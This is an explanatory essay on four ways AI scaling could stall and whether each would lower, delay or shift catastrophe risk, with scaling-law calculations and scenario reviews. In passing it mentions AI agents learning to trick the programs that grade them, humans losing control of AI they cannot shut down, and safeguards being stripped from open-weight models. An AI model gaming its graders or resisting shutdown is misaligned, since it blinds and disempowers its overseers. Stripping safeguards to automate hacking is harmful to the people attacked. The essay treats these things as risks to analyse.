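# How AI scaling could stall, and what each kind of stall would mean for risk

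## What AI scaling is, and four ways it could stall

AI scaling is the practice of making artificial-intelligence systems more capable by spending more computing power, data and money on them. It accounts for much of the recent progress in large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The research institute Epoch AI, in *Trends in AI* (2026), estimates that the computing power used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold in total. A stall would be a large and lasting fall in the rate at which the best systems improve. It could happen because developers run short of electricity or chips, of text to train on, or of investors' money, or because further spending improves their systems too little. The consequences would depend on the cause. For example, developers who run short of text can still use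 their chips, whereas a collapse in spending can leave both chips and text unused.

### Training a model and running it

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. It reads and writes text in tokens, pieces of text that are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. Engineers measure compute, the total work of training or running a model, in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single addition or multiplication. In a study of the limits on scaling to 2030, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, probably took about 2×10²⁵ FLOP to train. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5×10²⁶ FLOP, or 25 times as many.

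Pretraining comes first. The model works through trillions of tokens, mostly from the web, predicting each next token from the ones before it, and after every batch an algorithm nudges the parameters so that the predictions improve slightly. A common rule of thumb for the standard design is

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and took about 4×10²⁵ FLOP to train, so the rule implies about 16 trillion tokens of text. Meta trained it on 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 72 days. Developers can run out of text even when they have enough chips, because a developer who doubles the size of a model usually wants to double the text too, which under the rule quadruples the compute.

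The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards good attempts. In one version, people rate the answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks them, for instance by running code against tests, and rewards the correct ones. The model generates its own practice material by trying repeatedly, so this stage needs little new human text but a great deal of compute. It also needs tasks with checkable answers. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) write in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, that the stages after general pretraining, which often consist of such tasks, have started to match and overtake pretraining as the most compute-intensive part of training.

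Inference means running the finished model. It takes roughly 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, so a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B uses about 8×10¹¹ FLOP per token. That is tiny compared with training, but it adds up over many users and long answers. "Reasoning" models use extra inference compute to get better results by writing out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis with expert nominees from over 30 countries, finds that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from compute at the time of use, and less from model size alone. It also notes that most of the compute AI companies pay for goes to research and development, so a compute shortage would affect experiments as well as finished products.

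Two yardsticks for the results recur in the debate. A scaling law is a fitted curve that relates a model's prediction error to its size, data or compute, usually in a form like

error = E + a × C⁻ᵇ,

where C is compute, E is the error that no amount of compute removes, and a and b are constants that researchers estimate from smaller runs. With b = 0.05, to take a round figure, ten times the compute cuts the removable error by about 11%. Bengio and colleagues report that such regularities have held across six orders of magnitude of model size. They add that nothing in mathematics compels them to go on holding, and that the curves predict technical scores and not what a customer would pay for.

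A time horizon measures how long a task an AI system can complete, based on how long the task takes skilled people. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, times people on a set of software and research tasks, gives AI systems the same tasks, and estimates the task length at which a system succeeds 50% or 80% of the time. For the best systems of 2025, Bengio and colleagues give a time horizon of a little over two hours at 50% but only about 25 minutes at 80%.

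### How the growth rates multiply

Developers get more out of each year's compute for three reasons, and the three multiply:

effective compute = spending × compute per dollar × algorithmic efficiency.

The first two factors together give physical compute, the number of FLOP that chips perform. Algorithmic efficiency covers everything that lets a developer reach the same capability with fewer FLOP, such as better architectures, training recipes and data selection. A method that reaches last year's score with a third of the compute triples algorithmic efficiency. Effective compute is the amount of physical compute a developer would need to match today's capability using older methods.

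Genewein and colleagues put the yearly growth of the three factors at about 2.5, 1.5 and 3. The product is 11.25, which they round down to tenfold a year. At that pace effective compute grows a thousandfold in three years. The same rates show what happens when one factor fails:

| Case | Spending | Compute per dollar | Algorithmic efficiency | Effective compute, per year | Years to grow 1,000-fold |
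|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three keep growing | ×2.5 | ×1.5 | ×3 | ×11.25 | 2.9 |
| Spending goes flat | ×1 | ×1.5 | ×3 | ×4.5 | 4.6 |
| Money grows but chips or power do not | ×2.5 | ×0.4 | ×3 | ×3 | 6.3 |
| Spending halves every year | ×0.5 | ×1.5 | ×3 | ×2.25 | 8.5 |

Only the first row uses estimated rates throughout; the others are calculated from assumed failures. Even the first row is imprecise, because Bengio and colleagues give a range of 2 to 6 for algorithmic efficiency, and that range alone means the product could be anywhere from 7.5 to 22.5.

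The lower rows are probably too optimistic, because they hold algorithmic progress at threefold whatever happens to the hardware. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report that Google DeepMind commissioned, cites some evidence that researchers need growing compute to find and test better algorithms. If so, slower growth in compute would also slow algorithmic progress, and the true figure in the last row could be well under 2.25.

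Applying the identity to a single training run gives a different answer from applying it to all the AI chips in the world. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* puts growth in the compute of frontier training runs at four- to fivefold a year, but growth in the world's installed AI capacity at only 2.3-fold. Runs can grow faster than capacity for now because one frontier run occupied only about 2.5% of it. At those rates, that share roughly doubles every year and would reach 100% in a little over five years. Growth in the largest runs must therefore eventually slow to the growth rate of installed capacity, even without a shortage or crash.

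### Four mechanisms

A compute wall is a physical limit on the growth of compute, set by electricity, chips, memory or factories. Buyers still have money, but they bid up the price of a fixed supply, which is why compute per dollar falls to 0.4 in the third row of the table. Epoch AI's study of the limits to 2030 estimates that the available power and chips would permit a training run of up to about 2×10²⁹ FLOP, but it leaves open whether anyone will pay for one that large.

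In an investment bust, spending on AI hardware and development falls sharply because investors stop expecting it to earn back its cost, even though supply is still available. A drop in share prices, such as the one in autumn 2026, is a sign that expectations are changing, but it becomes a bust only if companies cut spending. Existing chips keep working during a bust, and orders already under way can add more, so the compute in use can keep rising for a while.

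A data wall is the point at which useful new human-made training data runs out while compute is still growing. It affects pretraining first. Developers can still buy larger clusters, but the extra compute goes to training on repeated or lower-quality text, which improves the model less. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that high-quality text will run out later this decade. Developers can shift compute to reinforcement learning and inference, which rely on other inputs, but the results depend on whether the tasks have answers a program can check.

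The last mechanism is diminishing returns, in which every input keeps growing but each further multiplication of compute brings a smaller useful gain than the one before. This mechanism does not appear in the identity, which ends at effective compute. How effective compute turns into capability has to be observed. Genewein and colleagues allow for anything from linear to exponential growth in capability from the same exponential growth in effective compute, and they do not claim to know which will occur.

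The list is not complete. Research may get harder as the easy improvements run out, which would slow the third factor and could happen alongside any of the four stalls. Governments or companies may also slow AI down on purpose. A deliberate pause can look the same in the figures as a compute wall or a bust, but the people who chose it can reverse it.

### Why the four are easy to confuse

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5, a very large model from early 2025, even though, as Bengio and colleagues recount, its technical improvements were in line with the scaling laws. The withdrawal could reflect diminishing returns (the gain was real but not worth the price), a data wall (too little fresh text for a model of that size), a compute shortage (too few chips to serve it cheaply), or thrift by a company that had to answer to investors. GPT-5 then beat it on a range of benchmarks, probably with less training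 compute, which counts against any general stall in capability. This result fits best with the view that OpenAI had found a better use for its compute than a bigger pretraining run, but it does not settle what was wrong with the bigger run.

Some evidence can distinguish between these stalls. When chips are scarce, rental prices rise and buyers have to wait, whereas in a bust, prices fall and machines sit idle. A data wall should hurt pretraining while reinforcement learning on checkable tasks still improves models, whereas broad diminishing returns should appear in every stage of training. This last comparison requires internal company data, and most AI companies publish little about how they train their best models.

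A model's bad reception may have nothing to do with any of the four kinds of stall. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the AI commentator Zvi found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved extremely hard problems but often failed to grasp what the user had asked for. Most of the feedback was negative, so someone who followed only the user reviews could have concluded that progress had stopped, even though Zvi considered the model highly intelligent but hard to work with.

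The mechanisms can also cause one another. Weak returns can end investment. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the compute for a frontier training run costs about $500 million and that the next generation will cost $1–10 billion, and they warn that companies may cut back sharply if revenue does not follow. A bust can lead to a later compute wall. A chip factory takes three to five years to build, and Epoch AI allows a similar time for a large expansion of the power supply, so if firms cancelled their orders in a slump, there would be a shortage if demand revived two years later. A compute wall can also bring on a bust by making each gain more expensive. A data wall may at first look exactly like diminishing returns, because outsiders see only a larger model that is not much better. Even when several mechanisms are at work, it is worth finding which came first, because that determines which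 inputs are still plentiful.

### Stalls in inputs and stalls in capability

Growth in an input can slow sharply without slowing the growth of capability, as has already happened once. By Epoch AI's count, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold a year in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Over much the same period, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose steadily. The index combines results from many benchmarks into one number, on an arbitrary scale where Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI reports that the top score has climbed by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 a year for models without reasoning. Reasoning gave developers a second way to turn compute into capability, and it outweighed the slower growth in chips. Conversely, under strong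 diminishing returns, chips, power and spending would all keep growing while the systems hardly improved.

Progress can also slow without stopping. Bengio and colleagues include two OECD scenarios that use older technologies to show the difference. Passenger aircraft got rapidly faster from 1930 to 1960, then levelled off at about 500 knots. Antibiotic discovery flourished from the 1940s to the 1960s, then continued at a slower pace. The antibiotic pattern looks more likely for AI, at least for its inputs. If physical compute froze completely and algorithms still improved threefold a year, effective compute would grow 27-fold in three years, compared with about 1,400-fold on the full trend. A dangerous skill that needs 100 times today's effective compute would then arrive in a little over four years instead of two.

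By autumn 2026 several measures showed no general stall. Epoch AI's dashboard of 5 November showed its index still rising at 14 points a year, and its *AI scaling* page showed compute spending growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) found the rapid improvement their title describes, and added that these capabilities were getting harder to measure. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives self-reported figures from the company's daily work, where the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks its agents completed on their own rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The writer Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, interprets OpenAI's data less favourably. He doesn't dispute that AI is still improving, but argues that the length of real tasks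 it can handle reliably is growing far more slowly than forecasts from benchmarks imply.

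## When a stall lowers risk and when it only delays or shifts it

If AI stopped improving, the chance of an AI catastrophe may well fall, as many people would expect. A catastrophe here means something on the scale of an engineered pandemic or humans losing control of AI systems they cannot shut down. But this expectation rests on several assumptions, and a stall could break any of them.

### From "scaling stalls" to "risk falls"

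Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. The abilities that could cause a catastrophe lie above what AI systems can do now.
2. The stall stops progress before AI systems reach those abilities.
3. The stall covers the dangerous abilities as well as the harmless ones.
4. The stall is permanent, or people use the extra time to make AI safer.
5. The stall does not end in a sudden jump that cancels the benefit.

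Some dangerous abilities may already exist. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the UK Government Office for Science, concludes that AI could do significant harm without dramatic improvements. A stall would not remove abilities that already exist, and falling costs would make them available to more people. Genewein and colleagues calculate that even if spending on AI hardware stopped growing, better chips and algorithms would cut the cost of running a fixed AI workload at least fourfold a year. At a fourfold rate, a job that takes $1 billion of compute today would cost about $250,000 in six years and under $1,000 in ten. If chips also stopped getting cheaper, a threefold yearly gain from algorithms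 would still bring the cost down to about $1.4 million in six years. A stall could still lower risk, because the tests did not show that the models actually help novices, and a permanent loss of human control probably requires more capable systems than today's.

Many stalls would only delay the dangerous abilities. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates such a delay, using a model in which a shortage of compute also slows algorithmic progress. The compute figures come from OpenAI's spending since 2018 and its forecasts to 2030. With the slowdown that those forecasts imply, AI that can complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. The 2033 date is mainly illustrative, and it assumes no "software-only singularity", a feedback loop in which AI systems rapidly improve AI software without needing more chips. Such a loop could make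 the delay much shorter.

A stall may also leave unaffected the abilities that matter most for risk. AI systems could stop getting better at open-ended work but keep improving at programming, where a computer can check the results, and better programming skills can make them more capable of cyberattacks.

A stall would give researchers time to find better ways to control AI systems and governments time to secure laboratories and computer networks, but this time is useful only if they use it. A stall would also make earlier warnings look exaggerated, which would make new rules harder to pass, and a stall caused by a lack of money could cut safety research too. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that a superintelligent AI could reduce most other existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future), including those from synthetic biology. Delaying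 it would leave people exposed to those threats for longer. On this argument, delay tends to lower total risk only if the risk from AI is high compared with all the others combined.

The last premise fails if progress returns faster than people can react. Chips or data that build up unused during a stall could allow a rapid catch-up. A new kind of model could have the same effect, and developers have more reason to look for one when they can no longer improve their systems by scaling. The Government Office for Science warns that slower progress could make institutions more likely to be "surprised" by a later breakthrough, but says they might also use the time to prepare.

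The argument can still hold despite some of these failures. If a stall is permanent, it does not matter how it would have ended. If some dangerous abilities already exist, a stall can still prevent worse ones, though risk falls by less than the full argument implies. A jump in abilities when the stall ends is more serious, because it can leave the world worse off than if there had been no stall.

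### Four questions to ask of any stall

The premises can be turned into four questions, which apply whatever the cause of the stall:

- Level: how capable are AI systems when progress stops, and which dangerous abilities do they already have?
- Breadth: does progress stop in every ability, or does it continue in some of the dangerous ones?
- Duration: how long does the stall last, and what do people do in that time?
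- Ending: does progress resume gradually, resume in a jump, or never resume?

If we know what caused a stall, we can usually work out some of its features but not others. If chips are short until new factories open, the stall will probably last a few years and end when the new supply arrives. We would still know little about how capable AI would be when it stalled, because that depends on when the shortage begins. Diminishing returns in every stage of training would cause a broad stall that might last for decades. It could end if someone discovered a better method, but nobody can say when that would happen.

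### A worked example

Suppose the yearly risk of catastrophe is 1% while AI capability is flat and 3% while it rises, and that the rise takes ten years. These numbers are invented for the example. The chance of getting through a year safely is 0.99 or 0.97, and the chance of getting through several years is the product of the yearly chances. For ten rising years the total risk is therefore

1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 26%.

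A ten-year stall followed by the same rise gives

1 − (0.99¹⁰ × 0.97¹⁰) ≈ 33%.

The stall has made the total higher, because the world still goes through all ten rising years and has added ten flat ones. Other cases give different results:

| Case | Yearly risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| No stall | 3% for 10 years | 26% |
| Ten-year stall, then the same rise | 1% for 10 years, 3% for 10 years | 33% |
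| Ten-year stall in which safety work halves the later risk | 1% for 10 years, 1.5% for 10 years | 22% |
| Stall that is still going after 20 years | 1% for 20 years | 18% |
| Ten-year stall, then a rise twice as fast with four times the yearly risk | 1% for 10 years, 12% for 5 years | 52% |

In this example, a stall helps if people use it for safety work or if it lasts. Safety work during the ten flat years has to cut the later yearly risk from 3% to about 2% to make up for the risk of waiting, and any larger cut lowers the total risk. A permanent stall avoids the rise in yearly risk, but its cumulative risk still passes 26% after about 30 years.

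The comparison depends heavily on the risk after the rise. The totals leave out those later years, as if the world were then safe. Suppose instead that the yearly risk returns to 1%. Over 20 years, the paths with and without a stall would each have ten years at 1% and ten at 3%, so both would total 33% and the stall would make no difference. If the risk stayed at 3% after the rise, the path without a stall would reach 46% in 20 years, compared with 33% for the path with one. The stall would look much better at that date, but the world would still have more dangerous years ahead.

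The example also assumes that some risk remains while capability is flat. This is hard to deny if existing systems can already help attackers, or if the 1% includes dangers that better AI might have reduced. If that risk were zero, a ten-year stall with no safety work would leave the total at 26%, and any safety work would be a gain.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between state risks and step risks helps explain these results. A state risk builds up for as long as the world stays in some condition. For example, the risk of an asteroid strike builds up while nobody can deflect asteroids. A step risk comes from moving from one condition to another. In the example above, the 1% is a state risk and the danger of the rise is a step risk. The reference entry *State vs step risk* calls AI perhaps the clearest case of a step risk, and notes that there is no general presumption for or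 against postponing such a step.

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) study the same trade-off with an economic model. They point out that once any risky technology exists, further development can also lower risk, by bringing protective technologies sooner and by making society rich enough to spend more on safety. Earlier work often treated stagnation as perfectly safe. In the 2024 version, they conclude that faster development typically raises total risk only if policy fails badly or if the speed itself adds danger. Their result applies only partly to an AI stall, because it concerns a change in the pace of all technology. If AI alone stalled, work on vaccines or secure software could continue, though without the help that better AI would have given.

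2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes a passage from the paper that separates the cases in much the same way. Permanent stagnation can lower the risk of a dangerous transition by avoiding the most advanced experiments, whereas moving those experiments to a different date leaves their total risk unchanged. The exception is when risk grows more than proportionally with speed, as in the last row of the table. If a rise twice as fast had only twice the yearly risk (6% for five years), the total after a stall would be 34%, about the same as for the slower rise. With four times the yearly risk, it is 52%. A jump at the end is therefore harmful if people handle fast change much worse than slow change, which seems likely when safety tests and new laws take months or years.

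Whether a stall lowers risk can depend on parameters whose real values nobody knows. *Differential technological development*, an early attempt at a numerical model based on survey results, found that faster AI progress could easily reduce the total risk of the most extreme catastrophes, but that other plausible values for a few parameters, all very hard to estimate, would reverse this conclusion.

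### How published scenarios treat a plateau

The *International AI Safety Report* includes a plateau as one of four OECD scenarios for 2030. Bengio and colleagues give several possible causes: diminishing returns, limits on compute or other inputs, a large drop in investment, and a lack of algorithmic breakthroughs. All of them lead to the same outcome, in which AI systems quickly do tasks that take people hours, but make mistakes and need a lot of human support. The scenario does not cover whether the cause of the plateau would affect the risk.

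*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), the OECD paper behind the scenarios, adds public caution and government policy to the causes. It sets the capability level by assuming that the time horizons of 2025 double once more and then stop, which for software means tasks of about four hours at a 50% success rate. Companies continue to adopt the existing systems and build products with them. That level is already out of date. The Government Office for Science cites a METR estimate of 12 hours for February 2026, so a stall that began now would leave considerably more capable systems in use than the scenario assumes. Hobbs and colleagues also consider some further algorithmic progress likely, which counts against a complete halt. They assign no probabilities, but the appliedAI Institute's *AI Scenarios for Europe* gives its own plateau scenario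 a 5% probability.

The Government Office for Science has two slowdown scenarios, and both get the lowest capability score, 1 out of 5. In "Slow Burn", progress slows after 2028 because of limited compute, limits in the design of current models and a shortage of specialised data. Defences mostly keep up with attacks, and the scenario scores 4 for security. In "Open Frontier", international conflict disrupts the supply of chips. Scarce compute pushes businesses towards cheaper open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and modify. Some users remove the safeguards, and criminals and states automate cyberattacks that last for weeks. This scenario scores only 2 for security.

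This comes closer to linking the cause of a stall to its risks, but it is weak evidence for that link. The office built the scenarios by choosing combinations of scores and writing a story around each, so the gap in security is an assumption. Even a capability score of 1 means systems substantially better than those of 2026, and in both scenarios AI outperforms human experts at cybersecurity. The scenario with the highest security score, 5, is "Augmented Growth", in which AI progress continues and earlier accidents lead governments and companies to take safety seriously.

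*The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes a stall that could end in two ways, depending only on whether one last training run works. Progress slows for years because high-quality data runs out, AI agents learn to trick the programs that grade them, and investors lose interest. One company then tries a run with five times as much compute as any public model has used. If the run brings only modest gains, AI shares collapse, and people have time to adapt to the tools they already have. If it succeeds, policymakers dismiss it as an isolated case. Four months later, a rival releases an open-weight model of similar ability, outsiders remove its safeguards, and a wave of automated hacking follows.

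## Diminishing returns from each added unit of compute

Researchers can predict fairly well how far a larger training run will lower a language model's prediction error, but they are much worse at predicting how much more useful the model will be or whether it will gain a dangerous skill. Much of the dispute over whether scaling has run into diminishing returns comes from treating the drop in error and its practical effects as one question.

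### The scaling law

The standard measure of prediction error is the loss. At each point in a test text, the model assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities. A loss of 2 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of e⁻², or about 14%. A loss of 1 would mean about 37%, and a loss of 0 would mean perfect prediction.

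Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and found that the loss fell along a smooth curve:

loss = (C₀ ÷ C)^0.05

Here C is the compute used to train a model of the best size for that budget, and C₀ is a constant that depends on the text. The relation held over eight orders of magnitude of compute. They advised developers to put most of any extra compute into larger models. With ten times the budget, the model should grow 5.5-fold and the training text only 1.8-fold.

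Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and arrived at a different recipe, in which the model and the text grow equally, by about 3.2-fold each. They put the disagreement down partly to the earlier team's training settings, which had made short runs look worse than they were. To test the recipe they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, on the same compute as an older model called Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a large range of tasks. Their formula has three parts:

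loss = E + A ÷ N^0.34 + B ÷ D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by training on a limited amount of text. E, estimated at 1.69, is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because what a person will write next isn't fully predictable.

### What it costs to halve the loss

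Under Kaplan's formula, halving the loss takes 2^(1 ÷ 0.05) = 2²⁰ times the compute, or about a million times. The result is sensitive to the exponent. Kaplan and colleagues also fitted their raw runs without correcting for batch size and got an exponent of 0.057, which lowers the multiple to about 190,000.

Hoffmann's formula gives a far smaller number. If a developer always splits the compute in the best way, the two penalties shrink together, in proportion to compute raised to the power

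−(0.34 × 0.28) ÷ (0.34 + 0.28) ≈ −0.1535.

Halving the reducible part of the loss takes 2^(1 ÷ 0.1535), or about 91 times the compute. The true figure is probably lower. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed the data from a published chart and found that the formula fitted it badly. Hoffmann's team confirmed that this was because their fitting program had stopped too early. The corrected fit puts the irreducible loss, E, at 1.82 and the exponents at 0.348 and 0.366. With those exponents, halving the reducible loss takes about 49 times the compute.

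Kaplan's formula has no floor, so its million-fold increase in compute halves the whole loss, while the corrected formula's 49-fold increase halves only the part above the floor. For a run like Chinchilla's, the corrected formula gives a total loss of 1.97, of which only 0.16 is removable. Using 49 times as much compute cuts the 0.16 to 0.08 and the total by 4%. Kaplan's formula would predict an 18% fall from the same increase. The corrected formula therefore predicts less improvement in total loss, even though its halving takes less compute, and it rules out halving the total because half of 1.97 is far below the floor.

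Kaplan and colleagues knew that their trend had to level off, because language is partly unpredictable. They guessed that it would break down by 9×10²³ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten. Training GPT-4 took more than 20 times that much compute. They had assumed that developers would add training text slowly, but developers added it much faster after Chinchilla.

The next table applies the corrected formula to Chinchilla's run and then to runs each ten times larger than the last, with the compute split optimally.

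| Training compute (FLOP) | Removable loss | Total loss | Fall from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9×10²³ | 0.157 | 1.974 | – |
| 5.9×10²⁴ | 0.104 | 1.921 | 0.053 |
| 5.9×10²⁵ | 0.069 | 1.886 | 0.035 |
| 5.9×10²⁶ | 0.046 | 1.863 | 0.023 |
| 5.9×10²⁷ | 0.030 | 1.848 | 0.015 |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the remaining reducible loss, so it lowers the loss by about two-thirds as much as the one before. Returns diminish in every row, and they were also diminishing in 2020, when developers were most excited about scaling. If scaling hit a wall, large runs would instead finish with a loss clearly above the curve.

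Even then, the curve itself might be wrong. The lower rows involve far more compute than the runs Hoffmann's team used to fit it. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the same formula to the smaller runs in the Hoffmann data and used it to predict the larger ones, and the predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened. A loss modestly above the prediction at 10²⁷ FLOP would therefore be weak evidence that scaling had broken down.

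### Ord's case that scaling is a poor bargain

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks these returns are terrible. In *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025), he defines accuracy as one divided by the loss, so under Kaplan's formula the compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy. Computer scientists rarely call a problem tractable if the computation it needs grows that steeply. He adds that better algorithms cut the compute needed each year but leave the exponent unchanged, so a given improvement in accuracy still multiplies the compute required by the same factor. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he said that developers have already halved the loss once by increasing compute a millionfold. They might manage a second halving, but a third is probably out of reach.

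The 20th-power figure depends on measuring progress towards a loss of zero, which no model can reach. Kaplan and colleagues suggested that distance from the lowest achievable loss would be more meaningful, and that even a small reduction in that distance might bring a significant gain in quality. Ord's other argument does not depend on the loss measure. By his figures, GPT-3 took about 70 times the compute of GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times that of GPT-3. Each step brought one clearly noticeable improvement, which people in most other fields would call a bad return on 70 times the resources.

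He accepts that paying for more compute can still be good business if the money a model earns rises much faster than its technical scores. He also thinks the inefficiency is a sign that better methods exist, since people learn to think without reading the entire internet.

In a forum discussion in early 2026, Ord separated three claims that often go together under the name of scaling:

- The law holds: more compute keeps lowering the loss along the expected curve.
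- Compute keeps growing: developers pretrain each new frontier model with much more of it.
- Each tenfold increase is worth having: the lower loss makes the model more useful in practice.

Ord accepts that loss falls predictably as compute grows, and would not be surprised if that trend never broke. He thinks growth in pretraining compute for frontier models has slowed, from more than tenfold a year to less than threefold. (Epoch AI's figure for frontier training runs is higher, at four- to fivefold, probably because Ord leaves out the later stages of training.) He also thinks that reductions in loss now bring smaller gains in ability, possibly because models have already been trained on most books and the remaining text is less valuable. He gives the example of a model trained on Wikipedia and an endless supply of nursery rhymes. Each tenfold increase in rhymes would keep lowering its loss,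 but the model would learn to do nothing new. Overall, he estimates that pretraining now contributes about half as much to AI progress as it did before GPT-4.

### Nesov's reply

In *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, a running set of notes on the forum LessWrong, Nesov disagrees most with the second claim. He argues that a lack of suitable hardware was holding pretraining back. To serve a model quickly and cheaply, a company has to hold all its parameters in the fast memory of a group of closely linked chips. In a comment on *How To Update if Pre-Training is Dead*, Nesov estimates that GPT-4.5 took about 3×10²⁶ FLOP, and that a run of about that scale needs a model with about 7 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, that model takes up 7 terabytes. Nvidia's standard eight-chip servers held at most 1.4 terabytes. Its newer 72-chip racks hold about 14 terabytes, but OpenAI would not have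 enough of them to serve such a model to all its users until the middle or end of 2026.

OpenAI could therefore train the model but offer it only at low speed and a high price. It could not do much reinforcement learning on the model either, because that requires running it an enormous number of times. Smaller models that had gone through this training then looked better. Nesov also argues that people concluded too much from a small increase in compute. Some of the models that made GPT-4.5 look weak had probably used about a third of its compute, whereas he expects the largest training runs of 2028–2030 to use over 100 times as much as GPT-4.5.

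One good objection came from a reader of Nesov's notes, who pointed out that the Chinese developer DeepSeek spreads one of its models over 320 chips in 40 machines, so engineers can partly get around the memory limit. The other is Ord's answer that if companies cannot afford to serve very large models, that helps explain why pretraining stalled and is not evidence that it didn't.

Ord and Nesov both accept the scaling law and agree that developers held back from training the largest models they could have. They differ on whether developers will keep holding back. Nesov expects machines with more memory to let Google and Anthropic release flagship models about ten times larger around the end of 2026. If those models arrive and are only slightly better, Ord's doubts about the third claim will look well founded.

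### Why the loss is a poor guide to danger

Kaplan and colleagues warned that smooth improvements in the loss might hide what look like sudden changes in ability. This is possible because a large gain in a specialised skill can have little effect on the average loss. Suppose that one token in 10,000 depends on such a skill, like spotting the flaw in a piece of security code, and that a larger model raises the probability it gives to the right token in those places from 1% to 90%. The loss on those tokens falls by 4.5, but the average over all tokens falls by only 0.00045, a fiftieth of the gain from the second-to-last tenfold step in the table.

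A small gain in accuracy on each step can greatly improve a model's success rate on long tasks. If a task has 100 steps and one mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 37% of its attempts, and one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time finishes 90%. An attacker using the model for such a task would notice the difference.

The reverse can also happen, as in Ord's example of the nursery rhymes. A tenfold increase in compute could carry a model past several dangerous thresholds or past none, and the scaling law doesn't predict which, so companies and governments have to test for the skill itself. Flattening returns, as measured by the loss, are no reason to relax these tests.

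### The evidence from 2024 to 2026

Talk of a wall peaked around the release of GPT-4.5 in early 2025. Journalists quoted unnamed engineers at OpenAI and Meta who were disappointed with larger pretraining runs, and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, thought that progress from pretraining had stalled. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives a less dramatic reason for the gap in very large models that followed: for a time, companies could get comparable gains far more cheaply by training existing models to reason. Bob McGrew, formerly head of research at OpenAI, expected interest in pretraining to return once the easy gains in reasoning were gone and each further gain there also required multiplying compute.

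None of this showed up as a general slowdown. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index rose by about 8 points a year before 2024 and has lately risen by about 14 a year. The best score went from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, a rate of about 16 points a year. METR's time horizon at a 50% success rate was 12 hours in February 2026. Its next estimate, for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, was "at least 16 hours", and METR considers anything longer than that unreliable with its current tasks. METR's figures are therefore good evidence against a stall up to early 2026 but provide little evidence about the months since.

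These measures are evidence against a wall, but they don't refute Ord's argument about the bargain, because they track progress per year and his argument is about progress per unit of compute. If effective compute grows about elevenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, the index's gain of 14 points a year comes to about 13 points for each tenfold increase in effective compute. At that rate, if physical compute stopped growing but algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the index would rise by about 6 points a year. This calculation is crude, since part of the recent gain came from a one-time shift to reasoning, but it shows how steady progress can depend on inputs that have to keep multiplying. Ord wrote in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* in February 2026 that he expected a noticeable slowing from 2027 onwards and not necessarily much in 2026, so the good results of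 2026 do not yet test his forecast.

### The price of the next step

The main consequence for risk is that diminishing returns make the next dangerous ability more expensive to develop, but not impossible. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI* (Lu, 2026) describes diminishing returns as a rising operational burden whose actual size depends on how efficiently developers turn hardware into useful training. The floor in Hoffmann's formula limits how well anything can predict human text. It does not limit ability, because models can learn further skills in other ways, such as from tasks that a computer checks.

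Suppose some dangerous skill needs 1,000 times the effective compute of today's frontier runs. Bengio and colleagues estimate that such runs cost $500 million each, so reaching the skill would cost $500 billion, more than any company is likely to spend on one model. But at the rates Genewein and colleagues give for chips and algorithms, the price falls 4.5-fold a year and reaches about $5.5 billion after three years, or somewhat later if scarce compute slows the work on algorithms. The high price would therefore delay the skill by a few years, depending on how much the richest developer is willing to pay.

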